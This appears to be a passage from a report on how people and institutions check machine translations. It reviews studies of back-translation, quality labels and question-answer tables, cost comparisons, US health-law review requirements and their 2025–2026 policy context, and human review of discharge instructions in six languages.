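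Different language models also miss some of the same errors. In Popov and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each missed between 25% and 32% of the serious errors. If their misses were unrelated, all three would miss only about 2%, but their combined report missed 18%. This is partly because combining reports can discard correct marks, and partly because some of the professionals' marks are debatable. Running one model three times missed 21.3%, so a user who wants several opinions gains a little more by asking models from different companies.

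### Asking the listener to say it back

Teach-back means asking the listener to repeat the message in their own words. A nurse sends her instruction through a translation app and then asks, "How will you take these tablets when you get home?" The patient answers in their own language, the app translates the answer, and the nurse compares it with what she meant. If she asks "Do you understand?" instead, a patient who has misunderstood will sincerely say yes.

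Unlike the other checks, which examine a text, teach-back tests what the listener understood. It can reveal that the patient misheard a correct translation, or that an instruction makes no sense in their home. It fails when the patient uses common sense to fill a gap in the translation, repeats only the easy part, or gives a wrong answer that the app corrects when translating it back. Ki and colleagues mention teach-back as something doctors already do across languages, and as a model for their question-answer tables, but they did not measure how many errors it catches.

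Patients can show what they have understood through actions that don't need to be translated back, such as putting the right number of tablets on the table or pointing to the hours on a clock. If the nurse practitioner in Flores's study had asked the mother to show how she would give the amoxicillin, the mother would presumably have reached for her daughter's ear, revealing the mistake.

Teach-back needs a listener who can answer, so it does not work for a printed notice. But a reader can ask the sender to check her understanding. The tenant could write to the housing office, in short sentences that she has translated into German, "I understand that I do not need to reply, because nothing has changed. Is that correct?" A plain "Nein" in reply would be hard for any app to mistranslate.

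### Cost and delay

Popov and colleagues estimated the cost of checking 10,000 passages, each with one translation.

| Checker | Cost | Human working time |
|---|---|---|
| Professional linguist | $48,920 | 3,542 hours |
| Fluent bilingual without translation training | $6,500 | 1,625 hours |
| Three language models, reports combined | $1,720 | none |
| GPT-5.4, one pass | $85 | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one pass | $20 | none |

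A professional's check costs about $4.90 and takes 21 minutes per passage, against 17 cents for the three models. A letter of ten passages would cost $49 and take three and a half hours. The linguists were marking every small error for research, so a professional who only had to confirm that the tenant must reply would be much quicker. The estimates also leave out finding a qualified person and agreeing a time, which Popov and colleagues count as a further burden of human checking in each new language pair. The pharmacist can back-translate a label in under a minute, while the patient waits.

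False alarms reduce the saving. Someone who reads Finnish would have been needed to dismiss each of the 19 on the Finnish manuals. A user without such a reader has to reword the text, delay using it or ignore the warning. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a back-translation raised people's trust without helping them spot poor translations.

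## What people decide with and without those checks

A check is useful only if the person who runs it then makes a better decision. Researchers have tested this by giving people correct and incorrect translations that they could not judge for themselves, and recording how they used each one.

### Deciding with no help

For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., where 452 visitors volunteered to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps after losing something. Each visitor read four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation. For every message, they said whether the translation seemed right and then chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. The first and last translations were correct, and the two in between contained errors.

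The researchers used three kinds of error and showed each visitor only one kind. Some garbled the English, as in "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the Spanish word meant "tree". Others read well and changed the meaning, but not in a way that affected the choice of picture. The most dangerous read well and made the wrong picture seem right. "Vi una historia cobrar vida" means "I saw a story come to life", but it was translated as "I saw history come to life", and the wrong picture showed a historical speech on a screen. The same mistranslation could be harmless or misleading depending on which picture the researchers put next to the right one.

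The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error and chose as accurately as they did with correct translations. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the broken English but not the fluent errors, and the misleading ones led them to choose the wrong picture more often. The 63 who knew no Spanish did not reliably rate even the broken sentences lower than the correct ones, although native English speakers had spotted those faults in a pilot. Perhaps people who know none of a language take an odd word for a name. But only about 21 of the 63 would have seen broken English, which is too few to conclude that people who know no Spanish notice nothing.

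Errors did not lower the visitors' confidence in their choice of picture. After each choice the researchers told them whether they had been right, which no translation app does. Visitors who lost points because of a misleading translation more often reported comparing the Spanish with the English, but the comparison did not help those without good Spanish. Xiao and colleagues also asked visitors how willing they would be to use the system again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 after harmless fluent errors and only slightly lower after misleading ones (2.90) and broken English (2.81). Both drops from 3.00 are statistically significant, but the difference between misleading errors and broken English is not.

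The researchers think people who did not know Spanish relied on the translations because they could not assess them and did not know what else to do, not because they were confident in them. This explanation may fit a museum game about a lost item better than a hospital, where users can at least ask for an interpreter.

### When both texts are readable

*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice lost meaning in a situation close to being able to read both the source and the translation. The 306 participants, recruited online and nearly all native English speakers, saw an English passage, a Chinese version and a final English text presented as a translation back from the Chinese. They were therefore in the same position as a sender who reads a back-translation, although the researchers had prepared all the texts in advance.

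Each final text came in two versions. One was a paraphrase of the original that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written to be easy to read. In the other, a researcher had restored some of what the paraphrase left out. Some participants read simple stories with sentences averaging 15 words. The others read passages from a 19th-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. Everyone rated the overall quality of the translation compared with the original, from 1 to 7. The table also gives word overlap, the number of content words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

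| Original | Version | Word overlap with the original | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Easy to read | 38% | 5.27 |
| Simple stories | Closer to the original | 71% | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | Easy to read | 14% | 5.21 |
| *Meditations* | Closer to the original | 45% | 5.23 |

Participants preferred the version of the simple stories that kept more of the wording, but they rated the two versions of the *Meditations* the same, although the easy one kept far less. Low overlap can also result from a good paraphrase, but the easy version also scored lower on COMET, a program that scores translation quality (0.67 against 0.75).

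Equal ratings don't prove that the participants missed the loss. Someone may know that an easy version of Marcus Aurelius leaves things out and still like it, and a single question about overall quality can't show whether they noticed. Mao and colleagues also used only two texts of each kind, and collected the ratings of the two versions in different periods. But having the original on the screen helps only a reader who can keep track of what it says, so their result is a warning for anyone who back-translates a consent form or a tenancy agreement, whose long sentences probably have more in common with the *Meditations* than with a children's story.

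### Trying the app out

Many people judge a translation app by testing it on something hard. In January 2025, when the United States seemed about to ban TikTok, more than three million English-speaking users moved to the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Within days the platform added a translation button that runs on language models. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) collected 6,723 comments under the 11 official posts that promoted the button.

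Two language models sorted the comments, and He kept the 4,519 on which they agreed. Of the 3,045 that expressed an opinion, 78% were positive and 18% negative. Opinions of translated private messages were worse, with 38% negative. The true balance may be less favourable, because He left out the third of the comments that the models found hard to classify, and these are likely to include sarcastic ones.

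Another 679 comments were tests of the button, and He read a sample of 136. Users mostly typed internet slang, abbreviations, single words and coded expressions, and were delighted when the button decoded them. Few tried ordinary sentences, and He warns that this could lead people to accept the button's output uncritically. Slang looks difficult to a person, but it is common in the data of a model trained on social media posts. Success with slang is therefore poor evidence that the model can translate a sentence like the one in the tenant's letter, where two ordinary words caused the trouble.

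According to He, the Chinese title of the platform's own announcement said that the translation function was here, while the English title read "Translation is coming". Someone who could not check the English against the Chinese would have thought the translation button had not yet been added.

### Rewording a message until it looks right

People who write the original text can accept or reject a translation, or reword the original and try again. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, with 52 English speakers who used machine translation to write messages in Czech or Estonian. Each participant saw screenshots of web forms, such as a special request on a hotel page, and had to convey the same message in the foreign language. The translation appeared as they typed. Depending on the form, they also got a back-translation,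 suggested rewordings, red highlighting of words that might be mistranslated, some combination of these, or no help.

At the end of each form, the participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later independently rated the translations on the same scale. Across 2,486 completed forms, back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points. The translations were also slightly better, but not significantly. Suggested rewordings also raised confidence, but quality stayed the same or fell slightly. The highlighting did not help.

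The gain in confidence was partly justified. The native speakers gave the translations an average of 4.19 and the participants' average confidence was only 3.59, so on the whole people were more worried than they needed to be. But their confidence hardly depended on which translations were good. The correlation between confidence and overall quality was 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Speed seems to have influenced them as well. They were about as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one (3.73 and 3.70), although the native speakers rated the fast system's translations lower (4.19 against 4.33).

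Rewording the English sometimes improved the translation and sometimes made it worse. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the system translated "English" as the Czech word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the error. Another participant first wrote that an ID had "expired", which the system translated acceptably, then changed it to "out of date", which produced an ungrammatical Czech sentence with a word closer to "obsolete". Neither participant could read the Czech to tell whether the change had helped.

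### Sixty-five doctors and 28 sentences

Emergency doctors often have nobody to check a translated discharge instruction before they decide whether to give it to a patient. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, put 65 doctors in the United States, none of whom knew Chinese, in this position. They chose 28 English sentences from real discharge instructions that were likely to be mistranslated, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three doctors who read both languages found 13 of the translations inadequate, and judged that 9 carried at least a moderate clinical risk.

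The 65 doctors first decided on all 28 translations without help. Then 35 of them saw each translation again with a back-translation by Google Translate. The other 30 saw each one again with a label from a quality estimation program, which rated the translation as consistent in meaning with the source, as keeping most of the meaning, or as keeping only some of it and missing significant parts.

The program gave the best label to 2 of the 9 risky translations and the worst label to only 2. It gave the middle label to both translations that the bilingual doctors rated highly significant for the patient's care, one about a drained knee and the other about a course of two antibiotics with doses. The table gives the share of doctors who made the right decision on some of the risky sentences.

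| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Right with a back-translation | Right with a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which epilepsy drugs to resume, and a week of another | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics to start, with doses | Highly significant | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | Highly significant | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderately significant | 89% | 40% |
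| Why the patient fainted | Moderately significant | 80% | 23% |

With back-translation, doctors stopped nearly all of the worst errors. With the quality label, they did well on the only life-threatening case, which was about epilepsy drugs and had the worst label, but nearly two-thirds would have handed over the sentence about the knee.

The doctors with the quality label did better overall. Mehandru and colleagues scored each decision by whether it was right and how sure the doctor was, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. On a scale from -100 (always certain and always wrong) to 100 (always certain and always right), the label raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. It improved doctors' decisions on bad translations but made them worse at recognising adequate ones, and these effects nearly cancelled out, because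 more cautious doctors withhold more of both.

Doctors given the label said they would be more confident using the tool in their work than those given back-translations, averaging 2.6 against 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the back-translations would have protected more patients from harm. For a medicine dose, back-translations seem the better choice, provided that a withheld translation leads to an interpreter. If the patient instead goes home with nothing in Chinese, the doctor's caution has a downside that this score doesn't measure.

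### Four kinds of help compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four of the checks in one experiment. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant imagined having a Spanish-speaking neighbour during the COVID-19 pandemic and read 20 sentences of official guidance in English, each with a Spanish translation. They decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review, then decided again with the help of one check, which stayed the same throughout.

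A quarter of the participants saw the Spanish with error highlights from the program xCOMET. Others saw an explanation of at most two sentences by the language model Llama 3, a back-translation by Google Translate, or a question-answer table made with the method described earlier. Bilingual judges considered ten of the translations good enough to share and ten not good enough.

| Help | Right decisions before the help | Right decisions with it | Bad translations held back | Good translations held back |
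|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all participants) | about 62% | | 50.9% | 26.7% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 24.7% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 29.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 19.5% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 15.2% |

Without help, people held back half of the bad translations and a quarter of the good ones. A coin flip would have held back half of each, so they did a little better than chance, probably because Spanish shares many words with English and most participants could recognise a few.

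Highlights barely helped, because people who can't read Spanish learn little from a highlighted Spanish word. One participant wrote, "I can't even judge how wrong/right the error detection is". Participants also rated highlights the most tiring form of help.

Written explanations led people to hold back nearly as many bad translations as question-answer tables did, but also more good ones than they had with no help. Participants had rightly wanted to share a good translation in 131 cases, and after reading the explanation they changed their minds in 31 of them. With back-translations they did so in 10 of 125 cases. People rated explanations, back-translations and tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, perhaps because an explanation tells them what to do. One participant's reason was "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish". A newer model would probably write better explanations than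 Llama 3, the 2024 model used here, but users would find a wrong one no easier to recognise.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong translation, or wrong advice about one. Ki and colleagues measured it as the share of decisions in which a participant was right at first and wrong after seeing the help. The share was 13.3% with explanations, 10.0% with highlights, 7.8% with question-answer tables and 7.2% with back-translations. With question-answer tables and back-translations, users make the comparison themselves and are not given a judgment of the translation's quality.

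The question-answer table had the best results, but its lead over back-translation was not statistically significant. The group that received tables had also done better than the back-translation group before either received help, at 65.9% against 60.3%, and both kinds of help improved decisions by roughly 11 percentage points. Each group had only 18 people, so a few careful participants can affect its results.

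Even with good help, people still chose to share many bad translations. Before seeing a back-translation, participants were ready to share a bad translation in 89 cases. After seeing it, they changed their minds in 37 of those cases and still wanted to share in the other 52. In 16 further cases, participants had rightly held back a bad translation but decided to share it after seeing the back-translation. Participants were worse at spotting bad translations than at confirming good ones with every kind of help except the written explanation, where the rates were about equal.

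### Why the findings on back-translation differ

Back-translation raised confidence without improving the text in one experiment, stopped dangerous errors without improving overall decisions in another, and improved decisions in the third. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Czech and Estonian messages | Chinese discharge instructions | Spanish COVID-19 guidance |
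|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a message and reword it | Hand over a translation or withhold it | Share a translation or ask for review |
| Measure | Quality of the final text | Right decisions, weighted by confidence | Right decisions, with and without weighting |
| Errors | The system's own, in mostly good text | Google Translate's own, in sentences chosen as risky | Mostly planted by researchers |
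| Return translation | A system trained on similar data | Google Translate again | Google Translate, which had not made the errors |
| Effect of back-translation | Confidence up, quality unchanged | More harmful errors stopped, overall score unchanged | Decisions improved |

The task was probably the largest difference. A user only has to notice a problem to withhold a translation, but to improve a message they also have to think of another wording, and that wording has to translate better. The Czech and Estonian translations were also good to begin with, which left little to improve. In about 41% of the forms, both the participant's confidence and the native speakers' rating were 4 or 5.

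The choice of measure explains most of the mixed result for doctors. Back-translation looks excellent on the nine risky sentences but useless on the average of all 28, where accepting a good translation counts as much as stopping a dangerous one. Which measure to use depends on the consequences of a mistake. Stopping dangerous errors matters more when the text is about a medicine, but a false alarm may be the bigger nuisance when it is an invitation to a school concert.

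The origin of the errors may explain why back-translation improved judgments of good translations in Spanish but not in Chinese. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers started from human translations and altered some of them. If they changed "severe" to "mild", Google Translate kept the change when translating back, so the participant saw it. Good human Spanish also comes back as good English, which rightly reassures people. In the Chinese experiment, Google Translate made the errors and then translated them back, so some could disappear from the English, as with the pharmacist's "müssen nicht". The English was also clumsy. For example, a sentence about placing an IV came back as saying that a patient was in hospital "because you lose consciousness after the vein injection". English like that gives a doctor reason to distrust the Chinese even if the Chinese is fine.

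The Spanish experiment therefore tested back-translation under favourable conditions, as did Oksanen's test with an untrained model, which also used planted errors. Someone who pastes an app's output back into the same app will probably benefit less.

### What the rates mean for a real leaflet

The translations in these experiments differ from those that people usually see. Half of the Spanish translations and nearly half of the Chinese ones were bad, because a test with two bad items in a hundred would need thousands of decisions to measure anything. Ki and colleagues also kept only sentences on which their bilingual judges largely agreed, which removed the doubtful cases. Nine of their ten bad translations had errors that would seriously change the meaning, such as an altered fact or an omission, and the tenth changed the strength of a word. Real errors are often subtler. English speakers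 can also recognize more in Spanish than they could in Kazakh or Amharic. Participants judged one sentence at a time, and the researchers prompted them to doubt each one.

The proportion of bad translations matters even if people are equally good at detecting each one. Mehandru and colleagues cite a test in which Google Translate's versions of discharge instructions risked clinically significant harm in 2% of sentences in Spanish and 8% in Chinese. If people with a question-answer table check 1,000 sentences and perform as they did in the Spanish experiment, they hold back 68.7% of the harmful sentences and 15.2% of the good ones. At 2%, they hold back about 14 of the 20 harmful sentences, let 6 through, and hold back about 149 of the 980 good ones. At 8%, they hold back about 55 of the 80 harmful sentences, let 25 through, and hold back about 140 of the 920 good ones.

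| Help | Harmful sentences let through, of 20 | Good sentences held back, of 980 | Harmful sentences let through, of 80 | Good sentences held back, of 920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 262 | 39 | 246 |
| Error highlights | 9 | 242 | 36 | 227 |
| Written explanation | 6 | 285 | 26 | 268 |
| Back-translation | 8 | 191 | 30 | 179 |
| Question-answer table | 6 | 149 | 25 | 140 |

In the experiment, about 82% of the translations that people held back with a question-answer table were bad. If the tool and people's skill stayed the same but 2% of sentences were harmful, only 14 of the 163 translations they held back would be harmful, or about 8%. If 8% of sentences were harmful, that share would be 28%. Most warnings would be false in both cases. People tend to stop acting on warnings after a dozen false ones, so they would catch fewer errors than the table suggests.

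The check still lowers the rate of harmful sentences among those people share, from 2% to about 0.7%, or from 8% to about 3%. Someone with a bilingual reviewer could send on only the 163 doubtful sentences instead of all 1,000, if they accept that the reviewer will never see 6 harmful ones.

Patients usually receive a whole leaflet. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a harmful error, and errors in different sentences are independent, the chance that a leaflet of n sentences contains at least one is

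1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If harmful mistakes occur independently, a 20-sentence leaflet has about a 33% chance of containing at least one at the Spanish rate of 2% per sentence (1 − 0.98²⁰), and about an 81% chance at the Chinese rate of 8% (1 − 0.92²⁰).

Errors are probably not independent. A leaflet about a rare condition, or one that a doctor wrote in abbreviations, is likely to contain several, while a plain one contains none. At the same average error rate, fewer leaflets would then contain any errors, and those that did would contain more. The 33% and 81% are therefore more likely too high than too low, although newer systems may also have changed the underlying rates.

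With question-answer tables, the chance that at least one harmful sentence gets through falls to about 12% at the lower rate and 40% at the higher. But the user will hold back about three sentences, on average, in a leaflet with no harmful errors. Only about 4% of such leaflets would pass without a false alarm, so a clinic that withheld every leaflet with a doubtful sentence would withhold nearly all of them.

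## Review by a qualified translator: what rules require and what review catches

In human review, a person who reads both languages checks and corrects machine output before anyone uses it. A clinic that withheld every leaflet with a doubtful sentence would soon need such a person to check and release those leaflets. American law requires human review for many health care texts, and researchers have measured its effect on short hospital instructions.

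### The American health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) interprets this as protecting people with limited English. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a guide from the advocacy group National Health Law Program, write that the ban binds virtually everyone who operates in the health system. It does not bind patients, who can photograph a leaflet and translate it with any app.

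HHS added a duty to review machine translation in 2024. It is paragraph (c)(3) of 45 CFR 92.201, which the government keeps up to date online in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if any one of these conditions holds:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
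- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Staff who read only English can apply all three conditions, because the conditions depend on the English text and its purpose, not on the quality of the software. Discharge instructions about a kidney medicine meet all three, and a map of the car park probably meets none. A canteen menu can meet one if it lists allergens. In a law firm's briefing, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, Nguyen (2026) expects many health care documents to meet at least one condition.

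The rule calls for review of the translation as a whole, so a hospital that sent a reviewer only the doubtful sentences of a consent form would probably break it.

In conversation, a translator cannot review machine translation before the patient hears it. When a patient needs spoken help, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter, and the patient may refuse one. Lawyers disagree on whether the review duty covers speech apps. HHS has described machine translation as text-based, while Youdelman and de Kervor include speech. Under either reading, a nurse who passes a phone back and forth must still offer the patient an interpreter.

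The same rule restricts the use of relatives. A provider may rely on a child to interpret only temporarily, in an emergency that threatens someone's safety, and the interpreter who arrives later must confirm or add to what the child conveyed. An adult companion may interpret if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the companion out of the room.

### Who counts as qualified

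HHS defines a qualified translator as someone with "demonstrated proficiency" in writing and understanding English and another written language. The translator must translate accurately and impartially, use any specialist vocabulary the text needs, and keep patients' information confidential. The definition does not specify an exam or a certificate.

In *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, a December 2024 letter to health providers, the HHS Office for Civil Rights warned that an employee's own claim to be proficient is not enough. A nurse who speaks Spanish with patients every day may never have written a medical text in Spanish. Hospitals that hire an outside company remain responsible for ensuring that its translators are qualified, according to Youdelman and de Kervor.

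The letter also allows an ambulance crew to use machine translation in an emergency if it has no other way to talk to a patient, while someone looks for an interpreter. A qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable afterwards. That check can correct the medical record or prompt a call to the patient, but it comes too late to affect what the crew did in the meantime.

For texts not covered by the three conditions, HHS advised providers to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter is not binding, and Nguyen points out that HHS had declined months earlier to require either such notices or review of every machine translation. Such a warning doesn't identify which sentences may be wrong, but it may still help patients who can call the clinic and speak to an interpreter.

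### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The review requirement was still in the online regulations on 20 July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

The court's reasoning may still matter for language access. Section 1557 takes its ban on sex discrimination from an older law, Title IX, and the judge held that HHS had read more into Title IX than it contains. Section 1557 likewise takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the parts of its Title VI regulations that banned unintentional discrimination (Federal Register, 2025), and HHS did the same in July 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS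 Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary by an association of non-profit care providers, notes that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. But a hospital could now argue that a duty to check translations goes beyond a ban on deliberate discrimination, and so beyond Section 1557. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

Weak enforcement could make the rule ineffective sooner than a lawsuit would. The HHS office that enforces the review duty is the same one that deleted the Title VI provisions, and patients who cannot read the source seldom know they have grounds to complain.

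### The 2025 change in federal policy

On 1 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made English the official language of the United States. It revoked a 2000 order that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Justice Department then withdrew its 2002 guidance for organisations that receive federal money, according to NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), a commentary by an immigrants' rights group. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* lists the four things organisations weighed under that guidance: how many people with limited English they served, how often, how important the service was, and what resources were available to pay for help.

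Attorney General Pamela Bondi told agencies how to carry out the order in a July memo, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). She asked them to consider which programmes could run in English only, and encouraged "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to cut costs. Agencies should translate mission-critical information accurately, she wrote, and note that the English version is authoritative. She did not mention human review or any other way to check a translation's accuracy. Her department also suspended LEP.gov, the government's website on language access, and she promised new guidance for public comment within 180 days.

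A note saying that only the English version is official shifts the risk of translation errors to the reader. If an agency sends out a machine-translated notice with the wrong deadline, someone who relies on it may learn that only the date in the English version, which they could not read, counts.

Youdelman and de Kervor stress that the order binds only federal agencies, does not require them to drop any translation, and does not change health providers' duties. A hospital must therefore still have a translator review a machine-translated consent form. A federal agency outside health care has no comparable rule for a machine-translated letter to the same patient, and the Attorney General encourages such agencies to use machine translation.

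The US Commission on Civil Rights, an independent body that advises Congress and the president, took nearly the opposite position in May 2026. Its report, *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), recommends that federal agencies apply quality controls to machine translation. The Commission also wants Congress to consider a legal test for when agencies must provide language help, based on almost the same four factors as the withdrawn guidance. Commissioners of both parties approved the report unanimously, but its recommendations are not binding.

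Becker's Hospital Review describes a two-step review, one of the report's recommended practices, in which a second translator proofreads the text or people with a stake in it look it over. The article's two writers work in language services, a field that would gain from more review. The two kinds of second step differ in what they can catch. A patient representative who reads only Somali can point out a confusing sentence but cannot know that a clause is missing.

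The Commission also surveyed community organisations, many of which considered hospitals better at language access than social services offices. The Commission thinks Section 1557 may be the reason. That is plausible, but hospitals already employed interpreters before 2024, and one study the Commission cites found that about a quarter of hospitals in areas of high need offer no language help.

### Rules elsewhere

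Federal agencies are pulling back on language access, but nine states and 31 local governments have adopted new laws or policies on it since 2020, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Shrinking Federal Role, State and Local Governments Step Up Efforts* (2026).

California's AB 3030 requires health providers to add a disclaimer to AI-generated patient messages that no human has reviewed, but does not require review. Texas requires providers to disclose the use of AI in care. Neither law excuses providers from the federal review duty. Another California bill, AB 1242, was pending in the state Senate when Nguyen described it in May 2026. It would exclude unreviewed AI output from the legal meaning of "translation" in this setting.

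European Union law on criminal cases regulates the quality of translations more than how they are produced. Directive 2010/64/EU entitles suspects who do not understand the language of the proceedings to written translations of essential documents, such as the charge and the judgment. A translation must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and the suspect can complain if it is not. The directive has no rule on machine translation. In asylum cases, EU law entitles applicants to an interpreter when they could not otherwise communicate properly with officials.

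A right to complain helps only people who can discover the error. The suspect reads the translation and the lawyer reads the original, so they need a third person to compare the two. The directive requires countries to try to set up registers of qualified translators and interpreters, which makes such a person easier to find. The American rule requires the check before the patient gets the text, so it doesn't depend on the patient suspecting an error.

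### What review added in six languages

*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tests what a reviewer adds. The study used 20 instructions, averaging 75 words, that doctors at a children's hospital wrote for families in 2023. Each was translated into six languages in three ways: by ChatGPT-4o with a simple prompt, by a professional translator working from scratch, and by a different professional correcting ChatGPT-4o's draft.

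Then 42 bilingual judges, six to eight per language, rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing how each one was made. Twelve were medical translators, 16 were doctors or nurses, and 14 were family caregivers. The table compares their ratings and gives the working time for each text.

| Language | ChatGPT-4o alone, against the professional | Reviewed draft, against the professional (overall quality) | Minutes to review the draft | Minutes to translate from scratch |
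|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally worse | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much worse | Better | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar | Better | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | Generally worse | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much worse | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Better | 9.0 | 16.5 |

Review helped most in Armenian, where judges rated the overall quality of the unreviewed drafts at 2.4, the professional translations at 3.6 and the reviewed drafts at 3.9. Across all languages, judges preferred the reviewed version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. Somali was the exception, where slightly more judges preferred the professional translation (42.5% against 38.3%).

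A reviewed machine draft can be better than a professional translation because the professional may be in a hurry, while the reviewer starts with natural wording and only has to correct it. Professional work in Armenian was rated 3.6 out of 5, which suggests that meeting the legal standard of a qualified translator does not guarantee a very good text.

The reviewed Somali drafts scored lower than the professional translations on adequacy and fluency, which only the medical translators rated. The drafts did as well as the professional translations on meaning, risk of harm and overall quality, which all three groups of judges rated. Brewster and colleagues suggest that translators may give more weight to completeness and language, and clinicians and families to the medical message. But only two translators judged each language, so the lower Somali scores came from two people. Agreement between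 judges was only moderate in every language except Armenian.

These are averages over 20 short texts from one hospital. If one text gives the wrong dose and the other 19 are excellent, the average is still high. The study therefore supports review as a way to produce good text overall, but it gives less evidence about how often a dangerous sentence gets through. ChatGPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, so today's reviewers probably start from better drafts.

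Review took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translation from scratch, which saves about 160 working hours per 1,000 texts. For Armenian, however, the draft was so poor that correcting it took nearly as long as starting again. Brewster and colleagues did not measure cost, which depends on a hospital's contract, or the time a text waits in the translation company's queue. Hospital translations often take days, so a family about to go home with a sick child may notice no difference unless a reviewer is on call.

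### How reviewers miss errors

A reviewer can read both texts, but a smooth draft still affects how closely the reviewer compares them. Brewster and colleagues warn that reviewers may rely too much on the machine, and that checking is itself mentally demanding. Their ratings don't show how many of the draft's errors the reviewers missed.

ChatGPT-4o's drafts were poor in both Armenian and Somali. Review of the Armenian drafts took 11.2 minutes per text, and the judges preferred the results to the professional translations. Review of the Somali drafts took 3.9 minutes per text, and the results scored below the professional translations on adequacy. The Somali reviewer may have rushed, or the Somali drafts may have had fewer obvious faults. There were too few reviewers to tell these explanations apart.

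The order in which a reviewer reads the source and the translation probably matters. For example, Google Translate turned an instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine into Chinese advice to keep taking it. A reviewer who reads the Chinese first sees an ordinary instruction and may then read "hold" with that meaning in mind, whereas one who reads the English first knows that the patient must stop and can see that the Chinese is wrong. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the draft contains no wrong words to notice.

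Better software may make reviewers less careful, because a reviewer who has corrected nothing important in fifty leaflets has good reason to read the next one faster.

The best figure for how much a professional catches comes from Popov and colleagues' English–Russian test, in which one professional found 65.3% of the serious errors that another had marked. If a reviewer caught harmful errors at that rate, about 28 would remain in 1,000 sentences that started with 80. Judging by the Spanish experiment, English speakers with a question-answer table would miss about as many, though that experiment used planted errors, which make the table look more effective than it is. A reviewer can also correct the bad sentences, which the English speakers can only withhold. The rate for harmful errors may be higher than 65.3%, since professionals can agree more easily on a reversed instruction than on a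 clumsy phrase, but a reviewed leaflet can still contain a dangerous mistake.

A second translator would help, as the two-step review assumes. The 28 missed errors would fall to about 10 if the two translators missed errors independently, but they tend to miss the same ones because both read the same fluent sentence. The second translator may also trust the sentence more after a colleague has approved it. The second translator can reduce this overlap by comparing the text with the source before looking at the first reviewer's changes.

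### Checking the reviewer without reading the language

An office with no bilingual staff depends on the reviewer as it depended on the software, because it can't judge either's work by reading it. The health rule requires providers to document a patient's request for a relative to interpret, but its paragraph on machine translation does not require a record of the review.

An office can create that record itself by keeping the machine's draft, the corrected version, the reviewer's name and qualifications, and the time spent. A file-comparison program will highlight the changes between the two versions, even in a script nobody in the office reads. How much change to expect depends on the language. An Armenian draft from ChatGPT-4o that came back unchanged would be a bad sign, while a Spanish one might have needed few corrections.

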